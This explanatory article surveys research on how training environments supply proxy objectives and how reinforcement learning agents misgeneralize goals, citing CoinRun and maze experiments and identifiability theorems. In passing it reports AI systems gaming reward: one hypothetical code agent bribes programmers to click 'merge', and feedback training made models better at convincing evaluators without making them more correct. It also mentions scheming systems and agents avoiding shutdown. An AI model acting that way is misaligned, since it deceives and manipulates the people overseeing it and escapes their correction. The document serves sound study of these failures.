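# Identifying which features of a training environment could become proxy objectives

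## What a proxy objective is and how an environment supplies one

In reinforcement learning, a machine-learning system acts and receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that the kinds of actions that earned reward become more likely. The system's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. The situations it meets during training, and how often each occurs, form the training distribution. Designers pick the reward and build or select the situations, but they cannot directly set what the trained policy will pursue once the situations change, and it may pursue something that merely accompanied the reward.

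The training objective is the reward that training computes (or, in other kinds of machine learning, the loss, a measure of error). The intended goal is what the designers want the system to pursue, which the training objective may not capture. The learned goal is what the trained system pursues, judged by its behaviour when circumstances change. A proxy is a feature that correlates with reward in training but can diverge from the intended goal elsewhere. A proxy that becomes the system's learned goal is a proxy objective.

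*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalises the idea by writing the true goal and the proxy as two reward functions. A policy is optimal for one of them in a given situation if no other policy has a higher expected reward there. If every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, training in that situation exerts no pressure against the proxy. Otherwise, the situation is a distinguishing case, and training there can penalise policies that are optimal for the proxy but not for the true goal. The test does not check whether policies that are optimal for the true goal are also optimal for the proxy, because the concern is a system that follows the proxy at the true goal's expense.

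### How training ties a proxy to reward

The standard classification of proxies comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They had in mind what they called mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that search through possible plans for those that score well on an objective stored inside the network. The classification depends little on the system being a mesa-optimizer, and it also works for goals that an observer attributes to a system based on its behaviour.

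The paper represents the task as a causal graph. Each node is an attribute of the task, such as how clean the floor is, and an arrow runs from one node to another if increasing the first increases the second. The training objective and the learned goal are both nodes. A system with the wrong learned goal can still do well in training if increasing some node X increases both. X may also be one of the two nodes itself, and the paper illustrates both of these special cases with a cleaning robot.

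Suppose the robot earns reward for clean floors but learns to pursue the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot raises the training objective as a side effect of pursuing its own. Hubinger and colleagues call this side-effect alignment. In deployment, the robot gets the chance to scatter the dust back onto the floor, and it does so because a dusty floor lets it sweep again. Sweeping still cleans the floor as it did in training, but the robot can now create more dusty floors to sweep.

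Now suppose the cleaning robot pursues the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to get was on the floor, so the robot cleaned the floor to fill the vacuum cleaner. This is called instrumental alignment, because the robot pursues the training objective, a clean floor, as a means to its own objective. The robot goes wrong in deployment when it finds a better source of dust, such as the soil in a potted plant, and vacuums that instead.

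In the general case, X is neither the learned goal nor the training objective, but something else that increases both. Hubinger and colleagues give no robot example of this case. Suppose the robot's learned goal is the hum of its vacuum motor, and in training the motor runs only while the robot is moving across the floor. Moving across the floor with the motor on then causes both the hum and the cleanliness, though neither causes the other. In a house where the motor can also run at the charging dock, the robot may stay there instead of cleaning.

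These failures can all happen while every causal link from training still holds. Deployment adds an action that raises the proxy without the usual benefit to the floor, and a system that pursues the proxy has reason to use it. Someone who checked only whether sweeping still correlates with clean floors, or clean floors with a full vacuum cleaner, would find nothing wrong. It is more useful to look for new ways of raising the proxy, and the direction of the causal arrow suggests which ones. The sweeping robot might undo its work so that it can sweep again, and the dust-collecting robot might get dust from somewhere other than the floor.

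A causal graph of the environment will not reveal every candidate, though. Hubinger and colleagues describe another robot, whose goal is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence and whose world model wrongly treats the dirt it removes as destroyed. It cleans well until its model improves. The link between cleaning and its goal exists only in that mistaken model, so inspecting the rooms would not reveal it. Hubinger and colleagues class this case separately, as suboptimality alignment.

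A coincidence in the training environment can also supply a proxy. In the same paper, an agent learning to navigate mazes gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach something red" would have earned the same reward. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may head for the door, head for a red object, or fail. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the point to anything that stays fixed throughout training. Its example is a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. "Book restaurants" and "book what she prefers" led to the same bookings as long as there was no pandemic, a condition no designer would have thought to list as a feature of the training environment.

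### From correlated feature to proxy objective

Three claims about a feature require different evidence: that it accompanied reward, that it affects a system's behaviour, and that the system pursues it. The red doors are a convenient example.

The maze layouts are enough to show that redness is a correlated feature, even before anyone has trained an agent. Redness qualifies as a proxy once someone can describe a situation in which going for red things and going for doors require different behaviour, such as a maze with a blue door and a red box. This makes redness a candidate, something an agent *could* come to pursue, but doesn't show whether any agent has.

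A cue is a feature that affects what a system does but has not been shown to be something the system pursues. Experimenters identify cues with a counterfactual test, in which they change one feature and hold the task fixed. For example, if an agent used to go to a red door but walks past it when the door is repainted and nothing else in the maze changes, its behaviour depends on redness. This doesn't show that the agent pursues redness, because an agent that pursues doors and uses colour to recognise them would also walk past, as would one that had learned to turn left whenever red fills its view.

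To call redness a proxy objective rather than a cue, the experimenter needs evidence that the agent pursues it. The agent should reach red objects from many starting points, by routes it never practised and around obstacles, and it should pass up blue doors to do so. Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they compare their subject with shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on an easy but unreliable feature. They study shortcut *reward functions*, whereas shortcut learning in general may involve only a shortcut policy.

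Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned evidence of pursuit into a calculation. They take the path that a policy follows in a new environment and compare two explanations of it. On one, the policy is an "agent" that is maximising some reward function R. On the other it is a "device", a fixed rule for acting with no goal behind it. Each explanation assigns the path a probability:

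P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | R) × P(R), summed over candidate reward functions R

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | d) × P(d), summed over candidate fixed rules d

If the agent explanation gives the higher probability on average, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. The same quantities rank the possible goals, since the probability of each R given the path is proportional to P(path | R) × P(R). Langosco and colleagues computed these quantities explicitly in a small gridworld. For a deep network, one natural way to get P(path | R) would be to train a new system on each R and record where it goes, but they acknowledge that this is intractable.

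The answer also depends on the starting probabilities P(R). Some restriction on the reward functions is unavoidable, because if every reward function is allowed, every object has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Shah and colleagues guard against this problem in their examples by requiring a non-trivial task on which the system achieves a near-optimal score.

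Even good evidence of pursuit doesn't show whether the agent in the maze is after red things or mistakes them for doors. A single trip to a red box fits both readings. The second becomes less likely if the agent can observe that the box brought no reward and heads for the next one anyway. Another approach is to look inside the network. *Outer vs inner misalignment* defines a goal as an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with the system's own estimates of how good those outcomes are. The goal is final if the correlation holds after controlling for other features, and instrumental if it mostly disappears. By that standard, an agent that values redness only as a sign of a door has an instrumental goal. The definition applies only to systems that estimate the value of outcomes, at least implicitly, and the essay describes it as less precise than a behavioural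 definition.

### Goal misgeneralization and loss of skill

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues require that, in the new setting, the system has the capabilities the intended goal requires, and that its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal but consistent with some other goal. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Langosco and colleagues require only goal-directed behaviour and low reward. The capability condition that Shah and colleagues add excludes a system that works coherently at something else because it can no longer do the intended task.

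Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how pursuing a proxy objective differs from losing skill. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot often shared the world and visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent lost its skill, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent steered smoothly around the obstacles and followed the bot from one penalty to the next. It had the information to do otherwise, because its observations included past reward.

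The follower's skill made its failure worse. An agent that acted at random, or not at all, would usually have finished with a reward of 0 or 1, while the follower accumulated a large negative total. This is why ordinary improvements to an agent can make its behaviour worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a model of how the world responds to its actions and a separate model of reward. A better world model should make the policy less clumsy in unfamiliar places, but if the reward model is biased, it also lets the policy plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

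Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that carry over to new situations, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but diverges from it later. They consider both preconditions easy to meet, since nearly every real-world problem calls for varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Neither precondition guarantees that the system will learn the proxy.

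### Proxies in the reward and proxies learned under a correct one

In the cases so far, the reward was right but the system learned the wrong objective from it. A proxy can also be in the reward itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats these as separate routes to misalignment. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making them more often correct. Because the reward was for convincing evaluators, a system that pursued it faithfully had a proxy objective. The report's example of misgeneralization is a game agent that was rewarded for getting a coin, but went to the place where the coin had always been and ignored the coin itself.

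Shah and colleagues distinguish misspecification, where the feedback is incorrect, from misgeneralization, where the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. Many writers call these outer and inner misalignment, respectively. Someone looking for proxies can find a misspecified reward by reading the reward closely and asking what would score well without being wanted. This will not reveal a proxy like the red doors, because the reward in that case is correct.

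*Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes a simple rule for classifying cases where a system behaves competently but undesirably in a new environment: score the behaviour with the original reward function. A high score indicates a misspecified reward, and a low score indicates a misgeneralized goal. The rule works well when the reward is a line of code and the new environment resembles the old one, but in real training it often gives no clear answer.

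Nobody may know what the feedback rewarded. OpenAI fine-tuned the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suggest that its training consisted mostly of innocuous questions, for which the goal "give an informative answer" led to the same responses as the intended goal. In that case, the failure would be misgeneralization. But the human raters were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, with some raters favoring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues don't settle on an explanation.

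The reward may also be undefined outside training. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes software changes and earns reward when human programmers approve them. It learns to pursue clicks on the "merge" button, and once it is capable enough, it bribes people to click. They call this misgeneralization, which is correct if the training objective was the programmers' honest judgement of the code. If the objective was the click, bribery satisfies it, and the reward itself was wrong. Both objectives gave the same rewards during training, so nobody can tell from the training record which one the designers were using.

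Both faults can occur in one system. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, designers may specify the goal imperfectly, and the system may then generalize badly from what they specified. *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the behaviour. If correcting a few examples would have been enough, the rewards are mostly responsible, whereas behaviour that would have survived extensive correction comes mainly from the learner's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others. The essay treats this distinction as a matter of degree, because rewards and inductive biases both contribute to every action a policy takes.

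## Why success in training cannot single out the intended goal

A policy can earn the highest possible reward in every training environment and still have any of a large number of learned goals. To find out which goals remain open, one can collect every reward function that would make the policy's behaviour optimal. For a policy π and training environments E₁ to Eₙ, the collection is

F = { R : π is optimal for R in each of E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ }

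An environment here means the situations, the available actions and their effects, but not the reward. If the policy is optimal for the training objective, then F contains that objective and every proxy for which the same actions were optimal in training. Success in training is the condition for membership in F, so it cannot distinguish between members. More training in the same environments doesn't help if the policy stays the same.

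*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses the name "training-compatible goal set" for the goals that fit a system's training. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call such a collection the feasible set in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

### The rewards that explain one policy

The formal results come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches an agent that acts optimally and tries to work out its reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the theorem for rewards that depend only on the state the agent arrives at. A policy π is optimal for R exactly when, for every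 action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. P_a holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, P_π holds those probabilities under the policy's actions, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent will collect from there by following its policy. Multiplying these values by P_π − P_a gives the difference in average next-state value between the policy's action and action a, and the inequality requires that this difference never be negative.

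Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in R, so the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour form a region. This region always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because all behaviours earn the same under it and are therefore all optimal. Observing the agent in another environment adds more inequalities, and the rewards that fit all the observations are those that satisfy every inequality.

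Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states will behave like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, a term that also covers the fact that a constant reward fits any behaviour.

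The ambiguity that matters for proxies is what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards fit the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. For example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also put a smaller value on a square y and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding too, and another layout shows that the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. In simulations on 10-by-10 grids with a top reward of 10, Amin and Singh tried to recover the reward from a single layout. Even with the best layout and settings they found, the largest error for any square was more than 5.

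### Reward changes that leave optimal behaviour alone

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how far a reward can change before different kinds of data would reveal the change. Their rewards can depend on the state s, the action a and the state s′ that follows. One permitted change is potential shaping, which picks any number Φ(s) for each state and sets

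R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Once discounting is taken into account, the amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it. Over an endless path, only −Φ of the starting state is left. Every path from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best path stays the same.

Another permitted change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose pulling a lever opens a left door half the time and a right door the other half. A reward of 1 for either door averages 1 per pull, and so does a reward of 3 for the left door and −1 for the right. Every policy earns the same average reward under both schemes, so it is impossible to tell them apart from a record of optimal behaviour.

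Skalse and colleagues also describe the full set of changes that preserve optimal behaviour. A new reward R′ has the same optimal actions as R if there is some function Ψ of the state such that

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under R. E is the average over the states S′ that might follow, and Ψ serves as the new value of each state. Seeing every optimal action in every state would therefore tell an observer which actions are best, but not how much worse the others are. Recordings of an optimal agent leave even more open, because they contain nothing about states it never visits.

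None of this matters if the system stays in the environment where it was trained, since every reward in F favors what the policy already does. Problems arise when actions have different effects than they did in training. Suppose that in deployment the lever opens the left door nine times in ten. The reward of 1 for either door still averages 1 per pull, but the reward of 3 for the left door and −1 for the right now averages 2.6. A reward of −17 for the left door and 19 for the right also averages 1 in training, but averages −13.4 in deployment. Pairs of rewards that average 1 in training can have any average in deployment.

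Skalse and colleagues prove in general that when the probabilities of moving between states differ between training and deployment, the training data does not determine the average rewards of the affected actions. For any averages we choose, some reward function produces them in deployment and still fits the training data. This result requires rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, reward cannot be moved between an action's possible outcomes, although other ambiguities remain.

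### When the designers know the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an unknown reward, whereas the designers of a training run know the reward they used. Langosco and colleagues argue that a similar problem still arises when features of the environment predict the reward in training but not elsewhere. The designers don't know which goal the policy learned. If they try to infer it from the policy's behaviour, the theorems above apply directly, provided the policy is optimal for that goal.

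Observers also don't know how the system models the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs two models of an environment that produce identical observations but lead to opposite decisions when an outside intervention fixes one variable. The system's goal is the same under both models, so an observer who knew the goal still couldn't predict what the system would do.

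A record of rewards contains more information than a record of behaviour, but it still doesn't fully determine the reward function. Skalse and colleagues show that knowing the exact total reward for every possible path from the starting states determines the reward function only up to potential shaping, with Φ equal to zero at the starting states, and arbitrary changes to transitions that no path can reach. In a maze where every red object is a door, reaching a red box is one of those transitions. Even if the designers' formula gives red boxes no reward, the learner never encounters a red box, so the rewards it receives can't show this.

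The set F also assumes perfect training, but real training usually stops short of the optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for this by assuming training can end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, where returns run from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of training situations that distinguish the true goal from the proxy. They prove that if α is at most ε, training can end with a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but performs badly on the true goal.

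A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in situations where the two goals agree and at most 1 in each distinguishing case. If distinguishing cases make up a share α of training situations, its average loss is at most α. For example, if that share is 1% and training tolerates a shortfall of 2%, the proxy can remain after training. The loss in deployment may be much larger. If a share β of deployment situations are distinguishing cases in which pursuing the proxy can lose more than C, the policy falls short by more than β × C on average.

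### The button and the lamp

Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which training may fail to distinguish two goals even though the training record does. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends only on the lamp. A system that pursues lamp light and one that pursues button presses will both press the button as often as they can.

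A person with a timestamped log could tell that the reward is for the lamp, because it arrives ten seconds after the button press. But the training algorithm selects systems by the reward their actions earn, and two systems that press the button at the same moments earn the same rewards at the same moments. Selection on behaviour therefore does not favour a system that pursues the lamp over one that pursues the button.

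The example also fits the mathematics of potential shaping. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per second, a lamp lighting worth 1 is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, at the time of the press ten seconds earlier. A goal that gives this amount for each press and nothing for the lamp assigns every sequence of presses the same discounted total as a goal that gives 1 for each lighting, as long as the episode doesn't end before the lamp lights. Even a complete table of totals would fit both goals, because it omits the timing of individual rewards, which distinguishes them.

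Some systems include a component that learns to predict reward. It would make errors if it expected the reward at the moment of the press, so it could learn from the timing. Hubinger and colleagues caution that training would still not determine what a learned model of reward predicts outside the training distribution.

If the wire between the button and the lamp were cut, a system that pursues presses would keep pressing, while one that pursues light would have no reason to. But adding this case to training would not discourage pressing, because with no way to light the lamp, every policy would get zero reward, including one that presses constantly. To discourage pressing, the designers would also have to add another way to light the lamp, such as a wall switch that takes time away from pressing the button.

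### Counting the reward functions that fit

A small example illustrates how much training can leave open. Suppose objects differ only in whether they are doors, whether they are red, and whether they stand at the end of a corridor. These three features have eight combinations. A yes-or-no reward function marks each combination as rewarded or unrewarded, so there are 2⁸, or 256, such functions.

Suppose training includes only two of the combinations. Objects with all three features earn a reward, and objects with none of them earn nothing. This settles two of the eight marks and leaves six free, so 2⁶ = 64 reward functions still fit. They include "is a door", "is red", "is at the end of a corridor" and "has at least two of the three features", as well as many with no short description. For a blue door halfway down the corridor, 32 of the 64 give a reward and 32 don't, and the same is true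 of every other combination missing from training.

With ten features there are 1,024 combinations. If training again includes only "all present" and "all absent", the rewards for the other 1,022 are undetermined, so 2^1,022 reward functions fit the training data. That number has 308 digits, and adding one more combination to training only halves it, to 2^1,021.

### What a list of candidates buys

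The task becomes much smaller if designers can list the candidates in advance. Suppose they know that the rewarded goal is one of 1,024 named single features, all of which have been present whenever the system earned a reward. They add a case in which the system earns the reward with the goal present and half of the proxies absent. This rules out the absent proxies, because they cannot account for that reward. If each new case omits half of the remaining proxies, rounding up, the number remaining falls from 1,023 to 511, then 255, and reaches zero after ten cases.

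The calculation assumes that the goal is one of the single features on the list and that designers can build cases that contain the goal but lack half of the remaining proxies. If the goal is "is a door", for example, the combined feature "is a door or is red" fits all ten cases, because each contains a door. Ruling it out requires a different kind of case, in which a red object that isn't a door earns no reward.

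Features that nobody named may also remain candidates for the learned goal. If the lighting is the same in all ten cases, those cases provide no evidence against a goal that depends on the lighting. An unnamed feature with a random 50% chance of appearing in each case has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing in all ten. Out of a million such features, about a thousand would remain candidates.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a game whose training levels always had a coin at the right-hand end. Their algorithm used unrewarded images from new levels to produce two hypotheses about the reward: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between two images, one for each hypothesis. A single choice was enough to identify the intended goal because only two candidates were left.

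Amin and Singh prove a similar result for an experimenter who observes an agent with a fixed reward. The experimenter pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the agent must choose one state from each pair. Keeping only the chosen states halves the candidates for the most rewarding state, so with 1,024 states the experimenter needs ten environments. A similar search finds the least rewarding state. The experimenter then offers the agent gambles between the best and worst states to measure the rewards of the other states to any desired precision.

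This works only if the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, which Amin and Singh consider unrealistic. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* finds less demanding conditions for agents whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their choices random. Observing such an agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can reveal its reward up to a constant.

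In these experiments the agent's goal doesn't change. Designers who add cases to a training set are trying to influence a goal that is still being learned, which is harder. A single case may rule out a proxy in principle, but if the case is rare enough, a policy that follows the proxy can still fall within the tolerance that Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe.

### Possible goals and likely goals

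We should be wary of treating these counts as odds. According to the essay *counting arguments in ai safety*, if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to the ten features, this reasoning would make the intended goal almost impossible to learn. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject a similar argument about schemers, which starts from the wide variety of goals a schemer could have. Schemers are AI systems that deceive people about their aims while planning to gain power.

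The three-feature example shows why the count should not be treated as odds. If a learner picked uniformly at random from the 64 fitting functions, its guess about any new combination would be no better than a coin flip. Trained networks often do much better than that on examples they haven't seen, so they cannot be choosing this way. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports agents with strong preferences among the features of their goal object, some for its shape and others for its colour. A strong preference could favour the intended goal or a proxy, so rejecting the odds is no reason to assume that training will succeed. The count shows only which goals are possible, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the same limited claim for their theorem.

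It isn't even clear what choosing evenly would mean. Lazzati and Metelli show that weighting all reward functions in a bounded range equally doesn't weight all policies equally. Suppose an agent can take prize A now, or walk on to a junction and choose between prizes B and C. If the value of each prize is drawn independently from the same range and doesn't fall with delay, walking on is best two times in three, because the best prize is equally likely to be A, B or C. But if the agent chose evenly between its two first moves, it would walk on only half the time.

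*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* argues that a trained agent is likely to avoid being shut down in a new situation. It assumes that the agent learns a goal and that this goal is drawn uniformly from those compatible with its training. If real agents are much more likely to learn some of these goals than others, they could be more or less likely to avoid shutdown than the paper suggests, depending on which goals those are.

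## Game experiments in which the proxy was known beforehand

Researchers can find out which of several compatible goals an agent has learned by training it where a known feature always accompanies the reward, then moving it to levels where the two no longer occur together. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) reported what they believed were the first such demonstrations with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues revises this work, adding experiments and replacing the term "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization".

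Their agents played games adapted from Procgen, a collection of simple video games in which a program generates the levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a few of them. Each agent was a small network that received the screen as an image and was trained from scratch on a single game. In most experiments, training used 100,000 levels and lasted 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

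### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin always lies at the far right, where there is a wall. This layout is older than the research on misgeneralization. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, with the coin already at the far right, to test whether skills carry over to new levels. With enough training, its agents learned to play nearly optimally on all levels. Because the coin was always in the same place, their success could not show whether they had learned "get the coin" or "go right".

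Koch and colleagues created distinguishing cases by putting the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run.

Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent in the same way, as a comparison for their own method, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. This is weak evidence that the agent was seeking coins, because coins often lie in the path of anything moving right. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got the coin 55.50% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may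 come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which was how often a policy that ignores the coin would hit it by accident. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level, so the coin may have influenced the agent slightly. The two papers score their agents differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

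The team then tested how much variety was needed to change the result. In 2021, they trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels, and the 2022 version extends the range to 20%. Agents ran past the coin to the end less often as the share rose. Most of the drop came from moving the coin in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000. One reader of the forum post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) estimated from its chart that this change cut such failures to about a third. The same reader noticed that agents in the chart died or got stuck more often as the share grew, so the variety may have made them somewhat less skilled.

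Shah and colleagues reproduced the original failure and varied the coin's position in another way, spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level during training. In testing, the agent went for coins anywhere in the level, so the training levels did not have to cover every position for it to stop relying on the end of the level.

### Moving right or reaching the wall

In 2021, the team described the learned objective as reaching the far right end of the level. But the agent's path would look the same if it were moving right, or heading for any tall wall that faces left. For the 2022 version, Koch and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. An agent that pursued the wall would stop there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better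 than "reach the end".

The test also showed that two parts of the agent, trained together on the same reward, had learned different proxies. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates help to train the actor but are not used to choose actions during play. On 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimates peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The critic had learned to assign high value to a place, whereas the actor had learned to move in a particular direction, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that it would stay at the wall.

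Looking inside a network only during training can mislead in a similar way. An earlier study of a CoinRun network had found that its value estimates seemed to respond to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco put that network into levels with moved coins, it ran past the coins, as their own agents had. The comparison is imperfect because the network came from an older version of the game with slightly different graphics.

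### Cheese in the corner

In the first maze experiment, the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese. The original Procgen game places the cheese randomly. The team trained the agent on a modified version with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it on the original. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

Weakening the proxy took more variety in the maze game than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Results in the original game improved as the region grew, but the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese when the region is small, so it loses little reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, a coin moved to a random place can be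 far from the end of the level, and an agent that runs past it may lose the whole reward.

The description "goes to the corner" was also too simple for at least some of these agents. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 area. In about 5,000 mazes with a junction where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It went to neither in some other mazes.

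Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the mouse's choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the junction to the cheese in steps, and from the junction to the cheese in a straight line. The model was correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Even after they accounted for the number of steps, the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when it was closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the surroundings affect which one it pursues, so someone trying to identify its proxy objective can't settle on only the cheese or only the corner.

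### Colour against shape

The second maze experiment removed position as a clue by putting the rewarded object in a random place. In the 2021 version, the agent trained to reach a yellow gem, and when it then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went to the star. In the 2022 version, the training object was a yellow diagonal line, and the choice was between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Both results suggest that these agents prefer to generalize by colour.

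Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a weakness in the 2022 result when they tried to reproduce it. The game shrinks the screen from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time, so an agent that chose the gem may often have been unable to see the line. The two yellow objects also had slightly different shades, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

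Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version to remove these problems, with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and pure-coloured objects that stayed visible. Training an agent took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000. In the main experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which set each network's starting weights and its selection of training levels. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching an object first in 80% of levels as a full preference for it.

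When choosing between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most of the agents remained competent, so the random seed alone had produced capable agents with different preferences.

The likely explanation is how the agents receive colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in red and green and low in blue. An agent can learn to find a yellow line using only the green grid, where a green line looks the same as the yellow line from training and the gem has the wrong shape. For an agent that relies on the red grid, the gem stands out and the green line doesn't. An apparent preference for shape can therefore come from which colour grid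 the agent happened to use. Background textures also differ in how much of each colour they contain, which may be why agents chose the red line less often than the green one. With plain black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more alike.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the explanation by having agents choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, an agent's choice here should predict its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It accounted for 56% of the variation in that second choice, a clear relationship but weaker than they expected. They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red grid. A yellow line looks identical to a red one in that grid, so they expected all the agents to prefer a yellow line to a red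 gem. Instead, the agents split about evenly, which doesn't fit the explanation at all, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not say why.

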